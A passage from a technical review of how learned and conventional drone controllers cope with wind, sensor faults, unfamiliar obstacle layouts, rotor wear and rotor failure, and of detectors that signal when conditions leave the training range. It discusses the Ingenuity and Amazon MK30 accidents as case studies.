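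Neural-Fly had the smallest error in every wind, including one twice as strong as any in its training data. However, its error tripled between still air and 12.1 m/s, and its lead over INDI shrank from 37 per cent at 4.2 m/s to 14 per cent at 12.1 m/s.

At 12.1 m/s, the full method's error was 12.9 centimetres smaller than the conventional controller's. The constant-basis variant, which has no learned network, achieved 10.4 centimetres of that reduction, so most of the robustness to strong steady wind came from fast updating. The network mattered more in the varying wind, where it cut the error from 12.1 to 6.9 centimetres. A method that only measures the force always lags slightly, because filtering out noise takes time. The learned basis functions predict how the force will change as the drone moves, which reduces the effect of this lag.

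The tunnel's wind was nearly uniform across the test area, and cameras in the room measured the drone's position. In an outdoor test with satellite positioning and winds of up to 4.9 m/s, the mean error was 7.5 centimetres.

### Several disturbances at once

Neural-Fly assumes that the residual force depends on the drone's state and on a condition that changes slowly, but some disturbances don't fit this assumption. A parcel on a string pulls in a direction that depends on its own swing, and a sudden shove doesn't depend on the drone's state. *Unified Meta-Representation and Feedback Calibration for General Disturbance Estimation* (Yang, Jia and colleagues, 2026) therefore gives the network a short history of states, because the last few states may reveal a parcel's swing that a single state can't.

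They also replaced the wind tunnel with simulation. Their simulator applied random forces of many sizes and speeds, so the network was not trained on any particular cause of disturbance. In flight, the drone updates a set of coefficients much as Neural-Fly does, then adds a correction proportional to the difference between the measured and estimated disturbance. With this correction, the limit on the final error depends on how fast the network's error changes and no longer on how large it is, so a constant network error does little harm.

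In a simulated test with the wrong mass and extra drag, the conventional controller's typical tracking error was 70 centimetres. L1 adaptive control reduced this to 17 centimetres, the learned model to 16, and the learned model with the correction to 8. The learned model alone thus tracked hardly better than L1, although its error in estimating the disturbance was less than a third of L1's. None of these controllers used Neural-Fly's basis functions, so the results don't show which representation is better.

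Yang and colleagues then flew a real quadrotor with a 100-gram payload, about 12 per cent of its mass, and a foam shell that increased drag. In one test the payload hung beneath the drone, and in another the drone flew through uneven wind from several fans. Training had included neither combination, but the correction reduced both the estimation and the tracking errors.

The most accurate version of the estimator, which solved for the best coefficients from scratch at every step, made the drone oscillate because its estimate changed faster than the motors and the inner control loop could follow. The team therefore did not use it for control in the wind test.

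### A policy that receives a wind estimate

Al Tasim and Sun estimate the wind instead of the force it causes. In their simulator, a network takes the last six seconds of the drone's motion and commands, along with longer averages, and estimates the wind's speed and direction. A learned policy receives this estimate and adds a correction to the thrust and torques of a conventional controller.

The policy was trained in winds of 3 to 12 m/s. In 225 test flights within this range, it reduced the typical horizontal error from 1.32 to 0.68 metres. To measure the wind estimate's contribution, Al Tasim and Sun flew the same policy with the estimate fixed at zero. The error was 0.99 metres, so they attribute 48 per cent of the improvement to knowledge of the wind. That share may be too high, because the policy had never trained with a reading of zero in a strong wind, and such a reading is an observation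 shift. A policy trained without wind information might have had an error below 0.99 metres.

They also flew the policy in winds of 13 to 15 m/s. Its error averaged 1.30 metres over 90 flights, 75 per cent less than the conventional controller's 5.19 metres. Al Tasim and Sun attribute much of this advantage to the failure of the conventional controller, which had an error of 47 metres in its worst flight. The policy degraded gradually. Its error was up from 1.03 metres at 12 m/s, and its worst flight had an error of 3.8 metres.

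The conventional controller had no integral term, so it could not remove the lasting offset that a steady wind causes. PX4's velocity loop has one, so a standard autopilot would probably have been a stronger baseline.

The test winds were also closer to the training winds than they appear, because the stated speeds apply at a height of 10 metres and the drone flew much higher, where the wind was stronger. In one example, 6 m/s at 10 metres became about 9.6 m/s at the drone's altitude. At that ratio, the policy's strongest training wind would have been about 19 m/s at the drone's altitude, and the simulator capped the average wind at 20 m/s. The network that estimates the wind had also trained on winds of up to about 20 m/s. The test therefore supports only a modest claim about extrapolation. Al Tasim and Sun have not yet flown the system on a real drone.

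### Reading the wind from the drone's own motion

A drone can detect wind without a wind sensor from how far it must lean to stay in place. In the simulator of Al Tasim and Sun, a steady lean of 7.5 degrees in a hover corresponds to a wind of 12 m/s. Their network estimated the average wind over a flight to within about 0.4 m/s. Its typical error in direction fell from 5.3 degrees in winds below 4 m/s to 2.1 degrees above 16 m/s, because a stronger wind has a clearer effect on the drone.

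This calculation relies on the drone's usual drag. If a bulky parcel doubles the drag, a wind of 8.5 m/s requires the same lean that 12 m/s did before. An engineer can distinguish wind from extra drag by flying the drone in opposite directions at the same speed. Wind from the west pushes the drone east on both legs, whereas extra drag opposes its motion through the air. Turning helps for the same reason. Al Tasim and Sun's estimates were best when the drone circled and worst when it flew a racetrack pattern with long straight legs.

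Residual forces can also reveal ground effect, an extra thrust that fades as the drone climbs a few rotor radii above the surface. Thin air is harder to recognize because a heavier load or worn motors produce the same shortfall in thrust. A barometer and a thermometer can help distinguish these causes, since air density is proportional to pressure divided by absolute temperature. If the calculated density explains the shortfall, the motors are probably working normally.

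### Ingenuity's last flight

Two well-documented accidents show how new surroundings can disable perception. Neither is reported as a failure of a learned controller, but a learned controller that relied on the same measurements would have received the same wrong information.

NASA's Ingenuity helicopter flew on Mars 72 times, although its designers had planned at most five flights. Its last flight, on 18 January 2024, was a short vertical hop. NASA JPL's *NASA Performs First Aircraft Accident Investigation on Another World* (2024) describes what engineers worked out from the flight data and later photographs.

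Ingenuity measured its horizontal speed by tracking features on the ground with a downward-facing camera. If a pebble 12 metres below moves across the view at 0.05 radians per second, the helicopter is travelling at 0.6 m/s. The designers had expected flat ground with plenty of pebbles. By its last flight, Ingenuity had reached a region of steep, almost featureless sand ripples.

Ingenuity climbed to 12 metres, hovered and began to descend after 19 seconds. About a second later, its navigation system could no longer find enough features to track. It was back on the surface within 32 seconds of take-off. The investigators think it most likely hit the slope of a ripple at high horizontal speed, which tipped it so abruptly that all four rotor blades snapped. Its first pilot, Håvard Grip, cautions that "multiple scenarios are viable with the available data".

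Speed errors can build up quickly without visual measurements. If the estimated tilt is wrong by 1 degree, the filter treats part of Mars's gravity as a sideways acceleration of 0.065 m/s². After 12 seconds, the estimated speed is wrong by almost 0.8 m/s. The helicopter may drift sideways even when the filter's estimate shows it holding steady.

The number of tracked features measures this problem directly. It falls over bare sand, in fog and in the dark, so a low count reveals the problem even if the cause is unknown. The count is useful as a warning only if it falls early enough to act on. Ingenuity was already descending when its camera could no longer track the ground, and it still had to land. Checking images of a landing area before take-off would give more time to choose another.

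A feature count can also miss a shift. For example, a night scene full of bright lamps may contain many features, but a network trained on daytime images may still misinterpret it. The day-to-night shift in aircraft taxiing is a related problem.

### Two Amazon drones that cut their own power

On 16 December 2024, two of Amazon's MK30 delivery drones switched off their propellers in mid-air within four minutes of each other at a test range in Oregon, one at 217 feet (66 metres) and the other at 183 feet (56 metres). A Bloomberg investigation, carried in Claims Journal's *Amazon Removed Backup Landing Sensors Before Drone Crashes* (2025), cites documents from the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB). According to this account, faulty lidar readings caused the software to register the drones as landed, and a recent software update had made the lidar more prone to errors in rain. DroneDJ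 (2025) adds that the update had increased the sensors' sensitivity.

The role of rain is disputed. FLYING's *NTSB Will Not Investigate Amazon Drone Incident in Texas* reports that the NTSB's final report found no rain in the area that day. RecallCheck's *AMAZON.COM SERVICES LLC MK30* reproduces the NTSB's record for one of the two crashes. The record gives the probable cause as "an improper altitude indication from a recent software update" and doesn't mention rain. It also lists the weather as good enough for visual flight, which doesn't rule out a light shower. The accounts agree that a software update and a wrong altitude reading were involved. If it was dry, the new software alone caused the observation shift.

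The previous model, the MK27, had two metal prongs under its body that pushed in on contact with the ground. According to one of Bloomberg's sources, its software confirmed a landing only if two of three sensors (the lidar and the two prongs) agreed. Under that rule, a false lidar reading at 66 metres could not have stopped the propellers unless a prong had also failed. Amazon left the prongs off the MK30. Amazon spokesperson Kate Kudrna called the report "misleading" and said it was irresponsible to assume that a different system would have prevented the accident. She also said that Amazon had found other ways to replicate the removed sensors, that the MK30 was safer than earlier models, and that it now used several sensor inputs to rule out accidents from a wrong lidar reading.

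The natural way to catch such a fault is to compare sensors. If the other sensors put the drone at 66 metres, a lidar reading of zero produces an innovation (the difference between the measured and predicted values) above any sensible limit. The comparison works best if the sensors fail for different reasons. Rain can cause errors in a lidar and a camera at the same time, so in rain a switch that has to be physically pressed is a better check on the lidar than a camera is.

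Amazon also found a clearer case of environmental shift at its site near Phoenix, Arizona, where dust could in rare cases interfere with the drones' altitude readings. The company paused drone deliveries in January 2025, and in March the US aviation regulator approved its changes to the altitude-sensing system.

### New arrangements of obstacles

A drone can also encounter unfamiliar surroundings when the air is clear and its sensors are accurate. *Flying on Imagination* (Zanatta, Malczyk and Alexis, 2026) studies what happens when obstacles are in new places. The drone navigates with a depth camera and a world model, a network that learns to predict what the drone will observe after each action. The policy learns largely by trying actions inside these predictions.

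They trained four world models, each with its own policy, in a simulated room with five upright panels. The panels stood in one fixed layout, in one of five fixed layouts, in positions spread evenly over the room by a mathematical sequence, or in fully random positions. Each policy then flew 200 times in each of these settings and in a harder room with ten randomly placed panels. The table shows the percentage of flights that reached the goal.

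| Training layouts | One fixed | Five fixed | Evenly spread | Random | Ten panels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed | 99.5 | 89.5 | 72.5 | 75.0 | 54.5 |
| Five fixed | 88.0 | 88.5 | 87.5 | 90.0 | 55.5 |
| Evenly spread | 97.0 | 96.5 | 92.5 | 89.5 | 72.0 |
| Random | 91.5 | 95.0 | 95.0 | 88.0 | 67.0 |

The policy trained on a single layout succeeded in almost every flight there, but crashed in a quarter of its flights among randomly placed panels. Training on only five layouts prevented most of these crashes, but did not help in the more crowded room. Nearly all failures were collisions, so the policies did not slow down or stop when the scene was unfamiliar.

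Zanatta and colleagues suggest that fully random layouts made learning harder than evenly spread ones. In the room with ten panels, the difference (67 versus 72 per cent) could be due to chance, with only 200 flights each, and another training run might reverse it.

The policies then flew a real quadrotor without further training. In a corridor with five panels, much like the simulated one, all four reached the goal in each of three attempts. In an L-shaped corridor with industrial objects, the policy trained on one layout failed all three attempts, while the other three policies succeeded in all of theirs. The difference between these four policies is clear, but one policy per training method is too few to determine how reliably each method works.

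The same world models can keep a drone flying when its sensor data is interrupted. The team repeatedly allowed 2.5 seconds of normal sensing, then cut off the depth camera and the state estimate for 5 seconds while the policy flew on predicted observations. The drone covered 24.7 metres in a corridor with obstacles and spent 66 per cent of the flight without sensor data. The predictions became less accurate the longer each gap lasted and improved once sensing resumed.

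Unfamiliar layouts are difficult to diagnose with the measures that work for wind, rain or sand, because the forces match the model, the camera finds plenty of features, and the sensors agree with one another. A world model provides another kind of residual, the difference between the depth image it predicted and the one the camera records. In tests before the policies were trained, the two world models trained only on fixed layouts made larger errors when predicting random ones. But error size was a poor guide to safety. The model trained on one layout predicted random layouts slightly better than the model trained on five, yet its policy later crashed in them two and a half times as often.

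## Physical wear, damage and rotor failure

A drone's bearings wear, its propellers chip, its motors weaken and its batteries age. Each of these changes is a dynamics shift, even if the sensors, simulator and surroundings stay the same. According to *Propeller Damage Detection* (2026), the propellers and motors need more maintenance than any other part of a drone. Impacts damage propellers, and motors often need new bearings after a certain number of flight hours.

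### One number per rotor

An effectiveness factor η for each rotor gives a simple description of wear. If k is the thrust constant and ωᵢ is the speed of rotor i, its thrust is:

Tᵢ = ηᵢ k ωᵢ²

The factor is 1 for a new rotor and 0 for one that produces no thrust.

A chipped propeller lowers η directly. The tips matter most because they move fastest. If each part of a blade produces lift in proportion to the square of its speed, thrust grows with the cube of the blade's length. Cutting 5 millimetres from each tip of a 300-millimetre propeller then reduces its thrust by about 10 per cent. *A Unified Statistical Framework for Multicopter Propeller Damage Diagnosis* (2026) covers damage of about this size on a six-rotor drone whose 300-millimetre propellers had lost 2 to 10 millimetres at the tip.

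Worn bearings add friction, so the motor draws more current at a given speed and has a lower top speed. A weak motor has a similar effect. In both cases, η stays at 1 if ωᵢ is the measured rotor speed, because the propeller still works normally, but falls if ωᵢ is the commanded speed. Worn bearings and chipped propellers also cause vibration, which disturbs the gyroscopes and accelerometers.

As a battery ages, it stores less energy and its internal resistance rises. Suppose a 16-volt battery delivers 50 amperes in a hard climb. With a resistance of 0.02 ohms, it loses 1 volt internally and supplies 15. If the resistance doubles with age, it supplies only 14. Because top rotor speed is roughly proportional to voltage, rotor speed falls by about 7 per cent and maximum thrust by about 13 per cent. The drone may still hover normally but lack thrust when it climbs hard.

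### Why feedback hides wear

If a propeller has lost 10 per cent of its thrust, η is 0.9. To produce the same thrust as before, the rotor has to turn 1/√0.9, or 1.054, times as fast. A rotor that used to turn at 10,000 revolutions per minute in hover now needs about 10,540.

The controller makes this correction without diagnosing the fault. Suppose a 1-kilogram drone has each rotor 0.1 metres from its roll axis and a moment of inertia of 0.005 kg m² about that axis. If one rotor lost 10 per cent of its thrust, the drone would roll 30 degrees in less than half a second without correction. The rate loop detects the rotation almost at once and speeds up the weak rotor, and its integral term maintains the extra command for the rest of the flight. The drone stays level at the right height, so wear appears in the motor commands before it appears in the flight path.

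Meanwhile, the drone loses control authority, the spare thrust it needs for corrections. The table shows the effect on one rotor of a drone whose maximum thrust was twice its weight when new.

| Effectiveness η | Hover speed compared with new | Share of top speed used in hover | Spare thrust, as a share of hover thrust |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 100% | 71% | 100% |
| 0.9 | 105% | 75% | 80% |
| 0.7 | 120% | 85% | 40% |
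| 0.5 | 141% | 100% | 0% |

A 10 per cent loss of thrust raises the rotor speed needed to hover by only 5.4 per cent, but it removes a fifth of the rotor's thrust reserve. The first visible failure is likely to come in a gust, a hard turn or the last minutes of a battery charge, when the controller commands more thrust than the weak rotor can produce. The drone then tips towards that rotor, and the controller cannot correct the tilt with further commands.

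A conventional rate loop beneath a learned policy hides wear in the same way. Without that loop, wear may show earlier, as a steady tilt or a loss of height.

### Adding up small deviations

Motor commands vary from flight to flight, so a small lasting change is hard to see in any one of them. The cumulative-sum test adds up deviations over many flights. After each flight, it updates a score S:

new S = max(0, old S + x − a)

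Here x is the latest deviation from normal and a is an allowance for ordinary variation. In a healthy system the deviations average zero, so subtracting a keeps bringing S back to zero. If the average deviation rises above a, S climbs until it crosses an alarm limit h.

Suppose x is the percentage by which a rotor's average hover speed, relative to the other three rotors, exceeds its value when new. In a healthy drone, x has a standard deviation of 1 per cent. With a = 0.5 and h = 4, eight flights might give:

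| Flight | x (%) | S |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | 0 |
| 2 | −0.8 | 0 |
| 3 | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| 4 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| 5 | 1.6 | 1.7 |
| 6 | 0.9 | 2.1 |
| 7 | 1.8 | 3.4 |
| 8 | 1.3 | 4.2 (alarm) |

From the third flight on, x averaged 1.2 per cent, which corresponds to a thrust loss of only about 2 per cent. No flight deviated by even two standard deviations, so a three-standard-deviation limit would have missed the change.

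If the deviations are independent and normally distributed, these settings detect a lasting rise of one standard deviation after about 8 flights on average and produce a false alarm about once every 340 healthy flights. A higher limit reduces false alarms but delays detection.

A heavier load or thinner air makes all four rotors spin faster, so comparing one rotor with the other three cancels most of that effect. But the comparison also hides wear that affects all four equally, and an off-centre load can cause a false alarm. The reference for a healthy rotor has to stay fixed, because if the software keeps recalculating it from recent flights, it shifts as the rotors wear.

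### Slower recovery as an early warning

A drone close to losing control recovers more slowly from small disturbances. This is an example of critical slowing down, which researchers also use to anticipate sudden collapses in climate and ecosystems. In a simple stable loop, a deviation shrinks by a factor φ between one measurement and the next:

next deviation = φ × present deviation + new disturbance

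After five steps, 3 per cent of a deviation remains if φ is 0.5, and 59 per cent remains if φ is 0.9. At φ = 1, deviations no longer die away. In this simple case, φ equals the lag-1 autocorrelation, the correlation between each measurement and the next, so an engineer can estimate it without a model of the drone.

In *Early warning signals for loss of control in complex systems*, Van Beers, Scheffer and colleagues (2026) studied a quadrotor with deliberately damaged propellers. They analysed 247 flights of about a minute each, in which the drone hovered, circled or flew between the corners of a box, sometimes in wind from a fan. The drone was either undamaged or had 10 or 15 per cent blade damage to one propeller. At 30 per cent damage, it consistently lost control and shot upwards while its rotor speeds oscillated. At 15 per cent, this happened occasionally in demanding flight.

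They processed the measured speed of each rotor in three steps:

1. They filtered the recording and reduced it to 500 measurements a second.
2. They subtracted a moving average of three measurements to remove the slower changes of normal steering.
3. They calculated the lag-1 autocorrelation over a sliding window of 0.6 seconds.

The autocorrelation rose with damage, whichever propeller was damaged. Van Beers and colleagues measured the effect with the probability of superiority, the chance that a randomly chosen value from the damaged group exceeds one from the undamaged group. It would be 0.5 if damage had no effect. Based on the median autocorrelation in each recording, it was 0.59 at 10 per cent damage and 0.76 at 15 per cent. The autocorrelation from a single flight is therefore weak evidence of 10 per cent damage. Even at 15 per cent, the undamaged value would be higher in about a quarter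 of comparisons.

The method also revealed faults that the team had not introduced. Damage to a rear propeller raised the autocorrelation more than damage to a front one, probably because the battery sat at the back and put more load on the rear rotors. Damage on the left had more effect than damage on the right, and the rear left motor ran 5°C warmer than the others. A drone with 10 per cent damage was hard to distinguish from an intact one in gusty wind, but 15 per cent damage was still detectable.

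The results show that autocorrelation rises with damage, but because all 247 flights ended without a crash, they do not show how reliably it would warn of a particular crash. The team calculated it after the flights, not on board. The method needs a reference from a healthy drone, and it does not identify the cause of a change or how much more damage the drone can tolerate.

A second quadrotor, built from similar parts but running different control software, could hover with 55 per cent damage. The first drone's lower limit therefore came mainly from its controller, not from a lack of thrust. Its controller relied on accelerometers to control thrust, and it overcorrected when vibration from the damaged propeller corrupted their readings. The damage thus destabilized the drone partly through an observation shift.

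In a follow-up simulation for *Indicators of resilience for autonomous control systems* (2026), van Beers, Kim and colleagues balanced a pole on a moving cart and increased the force tipping it over. When they doubled this force, the average angle error rose only slightly, from 0.0024 to 0.0028 radians, but the autocorrelation rose from 0.74 to 0.79. When they tripled it, the pole fell in 98 per cent of runs. They also advise using a moving average that covers at most a quarter of the period of the slowest oscillation of interest, and an autocorrelation window at least eight times as long as the moving average.

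### Would the warning work for a learned controller?

The experiments didn't test the warning with a learned policy, since both drones and the simulated cart used conventional controllers. The mathematics doesn't depend on how the controller was designed, though. If a policy's commands vary smoothly with its inputs, small deviations near hover still shrink by some factor, and that factor approaches 1 as the loop becomes unstable. The method should carry over most directly to a policy that commands rotation rates and leaves a conventional rate loop in place, because vibration can destabilize that inner loop in the same way.

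Two features of learned policies could make critical slowing down a less reliable warning of instability. First, a policy may work well up to the edge of its training data and then issue a bad command. The drone then becomes unstable suddenly, and critical slowing down gives no warning of sudden transitions. Second, retraining can change the normal autocorrelation, for example if the new reward discourages abrupt commands, so each new version of a policy would need its own reference flights with undamaged hardware. A policy that adapts in flight is harder to monitor, because its normal autocorrelation may change while the propeller is wearing.

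### When a rotor stops completely

In the extreme case, a rotor fails abruptly and its effectiveness drops to zero. A quadrotor needs all four rotors to control thrust, roll, pitch and yaw independently. If one stops, the diagonally opposite rotor must also produce almost no thrust, because nothing balances it. The other two then carry the whole weight, so each must produce twice its normal hover thrust and spin at 1.41 times its normal hover speed.

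Those two rotors spin in the same direction, so their torques on the body add up instead of cancelling. The drone spins faster and faster until air resistance balances the torque. A fault-tolerant controller stops controlling the heading and uses the remaining rotors to control height, tilt and position while the drone spins.

It has to make this change quickly. If the 1-kilogram drone described above loses all thrust from one rotor and the other rotors don't respond, it will have rolled 14 degrees after 0.1 seconds and 88 degrees after 0.25 seconds.

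Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rotor-Failure-Aware Quadrotors Flight in Unknown Environments*, built a system that detects the failure, changes the controller and replans the route. It uses a different test for each kind of failure:

- **Stopped motor.** The software compares measured and commanded motor speeds. If the measured speed is 20 per cent of the command or less, it treats the motor as failed.
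- **Lost propeller.** The motor still turns, so its speed looks normal. The software calculates the force and torque that the rotors should be producing, compares them with the drone's measured motion, and works out which rotor's missing thrust would explain the difference.
- **Failure at take-off.** The drone should rise straight up, so a sharp sideways acceleration or rotation identifies the failed corner.

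The result goes to a model predictive controller, which sets the failed rotor's maximum thrust to zero and stops prioritizing heading. It also goes to the route planner, which lowers the permitted acceleration on the cautious assumption that only two rotors can provide thrust.

In simulated flights at 2 m/s, the system detected a lost propeller in 0.18 seconds and a stopped motor in 0.03 seconds, and the drone survived 90 and 100 per cent of these flights respectively. An existing detection method took 0.25 and 0.23 seconds, and the drone survived 60 and 70 per cent. Both versions used the same kind of predictive controller, so the earlier detection probably explains much of the difference. Each group had only 20 flights, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

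Zhou and colleagues then tested a real 1.15-kilogram drone. When an operator jammed a propeller with a wooden stick while it hovered, the software detected the failure within about 27 milliseconds. The drone fell from 1 metre to 0.45 metres, recovered its height and spun at 11 radians per second (almost two turns a second).

Spinning also blurs camera images, distorts lidar scans and adds a centrifugal acceleration to the accelerometer readings. The drone therefore has four small plates on its landing gear to slow the spin, and a lidar that covers all horizontal directions. It avoided moving obstacles indoors for 67 seconds with one propeller removed. It also flew through a forest at 0.8 m/s with a failed rotor, passing through a gap less than 1 metre wide. The system doesn't handle the loss of two rotors, and strong wind remains a problem.

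This controller is conventional rather than learned, as is the one in *Quasi-Static Fault-Tolerant Feedback Control of a Quadrotor under Rotor Failure* (2026), which has a mathematical guarantee that the drone stays on its path. The paper demonstrates it in simulation, where the fault-tolerant controller takes over at the moment of failure, so the test doesn't include any delay in detecting the failure.

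Drones with more rotors than they need can tolerate slower detection of a failed motor. *Methods for Robust Learning-Based Control* (O'Connell, 2023) estimates the effectiveness of every motor on such a drone, using a penalty that favours explanations with few failed motors. The method identified some failures at once and others after 5 to 10 seconds, which would be far too late for a quadrotor that had lost a rotor.

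### Learned controllers with damaged rotors

There is less evidence for learned controllers, especially when a rotor fails completely. Habib, Maqsood and Fayyaz ud Din (2025), in *Fault Tolerant Control of a Quadcopter using Reinforcement Learning*, kept a simulated quadrotor in the air on three rotors using two methods. The first evaluates the possible actions at every step. It maintains height unless the drone spins faster than 10 radians per second, when it briefly gives up height to slow the spin. The paper gives this method's longest hover as 50 minutes in the results and 10 minutes in the conclusion. The second method trained a neural network, which kept the drone hovering for about 170 seconds after more than 130,000 practice flights. The simulator ignored aerodynamic drag on the body, and neither controller has flown a real drone.

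Simulated results are stronger for partial damage. *Reinforcement Learning-based Fault-Tolerant Control for Quadrotor with Online Transformer Adaptation* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) used recent flight data to adjust a policy to weakened rotors. The method succeeded in 95 per cent of simulated tests, compared with 86 per cent for existing adaptation methods. In *Quadrotor Morpho-Transition* (2025), a policy trained without damage recovered from many simulated pushes when three thrusters lost 10 to 20 per cent of their effectiveness and the fourth gained 10 per cent. A model predictive controller failed almost every push test, but it was using a model of the undamaged vehicle. According to the paper, it should do much better with an estimate of the damage.

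In *MAVEN*, Zhou, Cao and colleagues (2026) went on to test their policy in real flights. A second network reads recent observations, commands and results and summarizes the drone's current dynamics in six numbers. The policy uses these numbers to choose its commands, so it can adapt without retraining. They trained it in simulation with thrust losses of up to 50 per cent on one rotor.

In simulation, a standard policy succeeded on 69 per cent of courses when one rotor lost 30 per cent of its thrust, and on 11 per cent when the loss was 45 per cent. A policy trained with domain randomization over the same range as MAVEN succeeded on more than 96 per cent of courses at losses up to 45 per cent. At a 60 per cent loss, which was outside the training range, it succeeded on 31 per cent and MAVEN on more than 70 per cent. Domain randomization was therefore enough for moderate damage, and adaptation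 mattered most beyond the training range.

For the real flights, the team replaced one propeller with a smaller one, which reduced that rotor's thrust at a typical hover setting by about 30, 45 or 70 per cent. MAVEN completed two courses at each level of thrust loss. A 70 per cent loss is close to the limit for normal flight. The drone's maximum thrust was 3.5 times its weight, so each healthy rotor could support 87.5 per cent of the weight. With 70 per cent less thrust, a rotor could support 26 per cent, slightly more than the 25 per cent it needs to support in a hover. The actual margin may have been larger, because a smaller propeller can often spin faster.

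These flights show that the policy can cope with a weak rotor on a real drone, but they don't establish a success rate. The team fitted each small propeller before take-off, so the flights also don't test a sudden loss of thrust in the air. An external camera system supplied accurate position and orientation, which avoided the errors in state estimation that damage can cause.

### Repair or retrain?

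An operator whose controller can learn to fly with damage may retrain it whenever performance drops. *Physical AI* (2026), a monograph from Shanghai AI Laboratory, warns that this can teach a policy to compensate for a machine that is wearing out. According to the monograph, a loose camera mount needs repair and recalibration, while repeated failures on an unfamiliar object that the robot sees correctly may justify more training.

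Retraining could hide a dangerous loss of thrust. A drone could retrain at η = 0.9 and again at 0.7, and follow its path equally well each time in gentle flight. By the second retraining, its worst rotor would have lost more than half its spare thrust, as the table of rotor effectiveness shows. Retraining could also keep a monitor from raising an alarm. If the monitor compares each flight with the latest learned model, the residuals return to zero after every update because the model now includes the damage.

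After a policy is retrained to compensate for wear, repairing the drone can cause another dynamics shift. Suppose the policy has learned to run one rotor 5.4 per cent faster to make up for a worn propeller. When a mechanic fits a new propeller, the same command produces 11 per cent too much thrust.

The case for adapting is still strong, because a drone that chips a propeller over a river has to keep flying until it can land. Some changes also need no repair, such as the falling voltage of a healthy battery during each flight. *Learning Agile Quadrotor Flight in the Real World* argues that a fixed policy must always fly cautiously to allow for wear, battery depletion and other changes, whereas an adapting policy can use whatever performance the drone has at the moment.

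An operator can let the controller adapt while keeping a separate, fixed record of the drone's condition when new. The software could estimate η for each rotor, use the estimate to improve control, and require an inspection if it falls below, say, 0.85. A similar rule for batteries could compare a battery's voltage with that of a new one at the same charge, current and temperature, to separate ageing from ordinary discharge.

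*Joint-Health-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Robust Robot Control Under Actuator Degradation* (2026) suggests that explicit estimates of wear can also improve control. In simulations of walking robots and robot arms with randomly weakened joints, policies that received a health value for each joint consistently outperformed policies trained with the same damage but without these values. On a real machine, the values would be estimates, and a wrong estimate could make the policy compensate for damage that doesn't exist or leave real damage uncorrected.

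## Detecting that conditions have left the training range

The innovation test and the cumulative-sum test each track a quantity an engineer chose in advance, such as a height reading or a rotor's speed. An out-of-distribution (OOD) detector can react to changes nobody anticipated. It compares a controller's inputs, often camera images, with the training data and raises an alarm if they differ too much.

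### Four kinds of detector

Distance detectors work with features, the numbers that a neural network extracts from an image or other input. They measure how far the features of a new input, z, lie from those of the training data. One common measure, the Mahalanobis distance d, has the same form as the normalized innovation score:

d² = (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ)

Here μ is the average of the features in training and Σ is their covariance matrix. Suppose the two features are a drone's forward lean and its forward acceleration, which had a correlation of 0.9 in training. If both are two standard deviations above average, the distance is 2.1. If the lean is two standard deviations above average and the acceleration two below, as in a sudden headwind, the distance is 8.9, although each value is ordinary by itself. A distance detector misses any change that its features do not capture. Features of a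 depth image, for example, contain no information about wind.

Reconstruction detectors use an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short code and then rebuilds it. It rebuilds familiar images well, so a large error suggests an unfamiliar one. But a nearly black image may be easy to rebuild because it contains little detail, while harmless new gravel on a landing pad may produce a large error. Similarly, the size of the prediction errors in Zanatta and colleagues' world models was a poor guide to crashes.

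A third approach trains several networks on the same task and measures how much their outputs disagree. Five networks might command between 9.7 and 9.9 newtons of thrust in a familiar hover, but anywhere from 6 to 14 at a tilt absent from the training data. This method misses errors that the networks share. For example, if the drone is carrying an unexpected parcel but its sensor readings are unchanged, all five networks would command too little thrust. The other detectors described so far would also miss the parcel if they checked only those readings.

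Sequential tests, such as the cumulative-sum test, add up evidence from a stream of inputs. They need several samples and can miss a single rare event, such as a bird flying in front of the camera.

### Guessing which image is newer

Luo, Sinha and colleagues (2022), in *Online Distribution Shift Detection via Recency Prediction*, built a sequential test on a simple idea. If conditions have not changed, no program can tell a new image from an old one more reliably than by tossing a coin. After each flight, their method follows four steps:

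1. It pairs one image from the new flight with a randomly chosen old image that it has kept out of training.
2. A small neural network guesses which of the two is newer.
3. The method updates a score M according to whether the guess was correct.
4. It adds the new image to its collection of recent ones and trains the network a little further, so that the network can learn to recognize changes it has never met before.

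After n guesses, of which S were correct, the score is:

M = e^S / ((1 + e)/2)^n

M starts at 1. Each correct guess multiplies it by 1.46 and each wrong guess by 0.54. These factors average 1, so if every guess is a coin toss, the expected value of M after the next guess equals its present value, which makes M a martingale. By Doob's inequality, the probability that M ever reaches a threshold C is then at most 1/C. Luo and colleagues set the alarm at 100, so the probability of a false alarm is at most 1 per cent over the whole series of flights. The 99 per cent innovation test, by comparison, has a 1 per cent chance of a false alarm at every reading.

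If the network always guesses correctly, M reaches 95 after 12 samples and 140 after 13, so the alarm cannot sound before the thirteenth sample. With pure guessing, M usually shrinks. One correct and one wrong guess together multiply it by 0.79, so after 20 guesses with 10 correct it is down to 0.09. Its expected value stays at 1 because a few long runs of lucky guesses make M very large.

The test can miss weak shifts, because M grows in the long run only if the network guesses correctly more than 62 per cent of the time. An alarm takes about 26 samples at 80 per cent accuracy, but at 60 per cent M tends to shrink even though conditions have changed, and the alarm will probably never sound unless further training improves the network. If e^0.4 replaced e in the formula, the test would detect such a weak shift after roughly 230 samples, but the fastest possible alarm would take 26 samples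 instead of 13.

The 1 per cent limit holds only if the samples are exchangeable, meaning that they are equally likely to appear in any order if nothing has changed. Successive frames from one flight aren't exchangeable because each closely resembles the one before, so Luo and colleagues use one image per flight. Their test can help an operator decide whether to make the next flight, but it can't protect a drone during a flight.

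### An aircraft taxiing at dusk

The method was tested in a flight simulator on an aircraft taxiing along a runway. A network estimated the aircraft's distance from the centre line from camera images, and a conventional controller steered. The network had been trained only on morning images. In evening runs, the aircraft consistently failed to follow the runway after about 6:20 pm.

The monitor started with images from 8 am to 5 pm, then received evening images in order. Over 100 trials, it raised the alarm after 14.5 samples on average, close to the minimum of 13. The average alarm came at 5:12 pm, 68 minutes before the failures began. At that time, the images still looked much like afternoon ones to a person. An older martingale test, based on each image's distance from its nearest neighbour in the data, raised the alarm at 7:25 pm on average and missed the shift in 34 trials. A version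 of that test using features from a neural network raised the alarm at 5:30 pm on average. In 300 trials without a shift, the monitor raised two false alarms, or 0.67 per cent.

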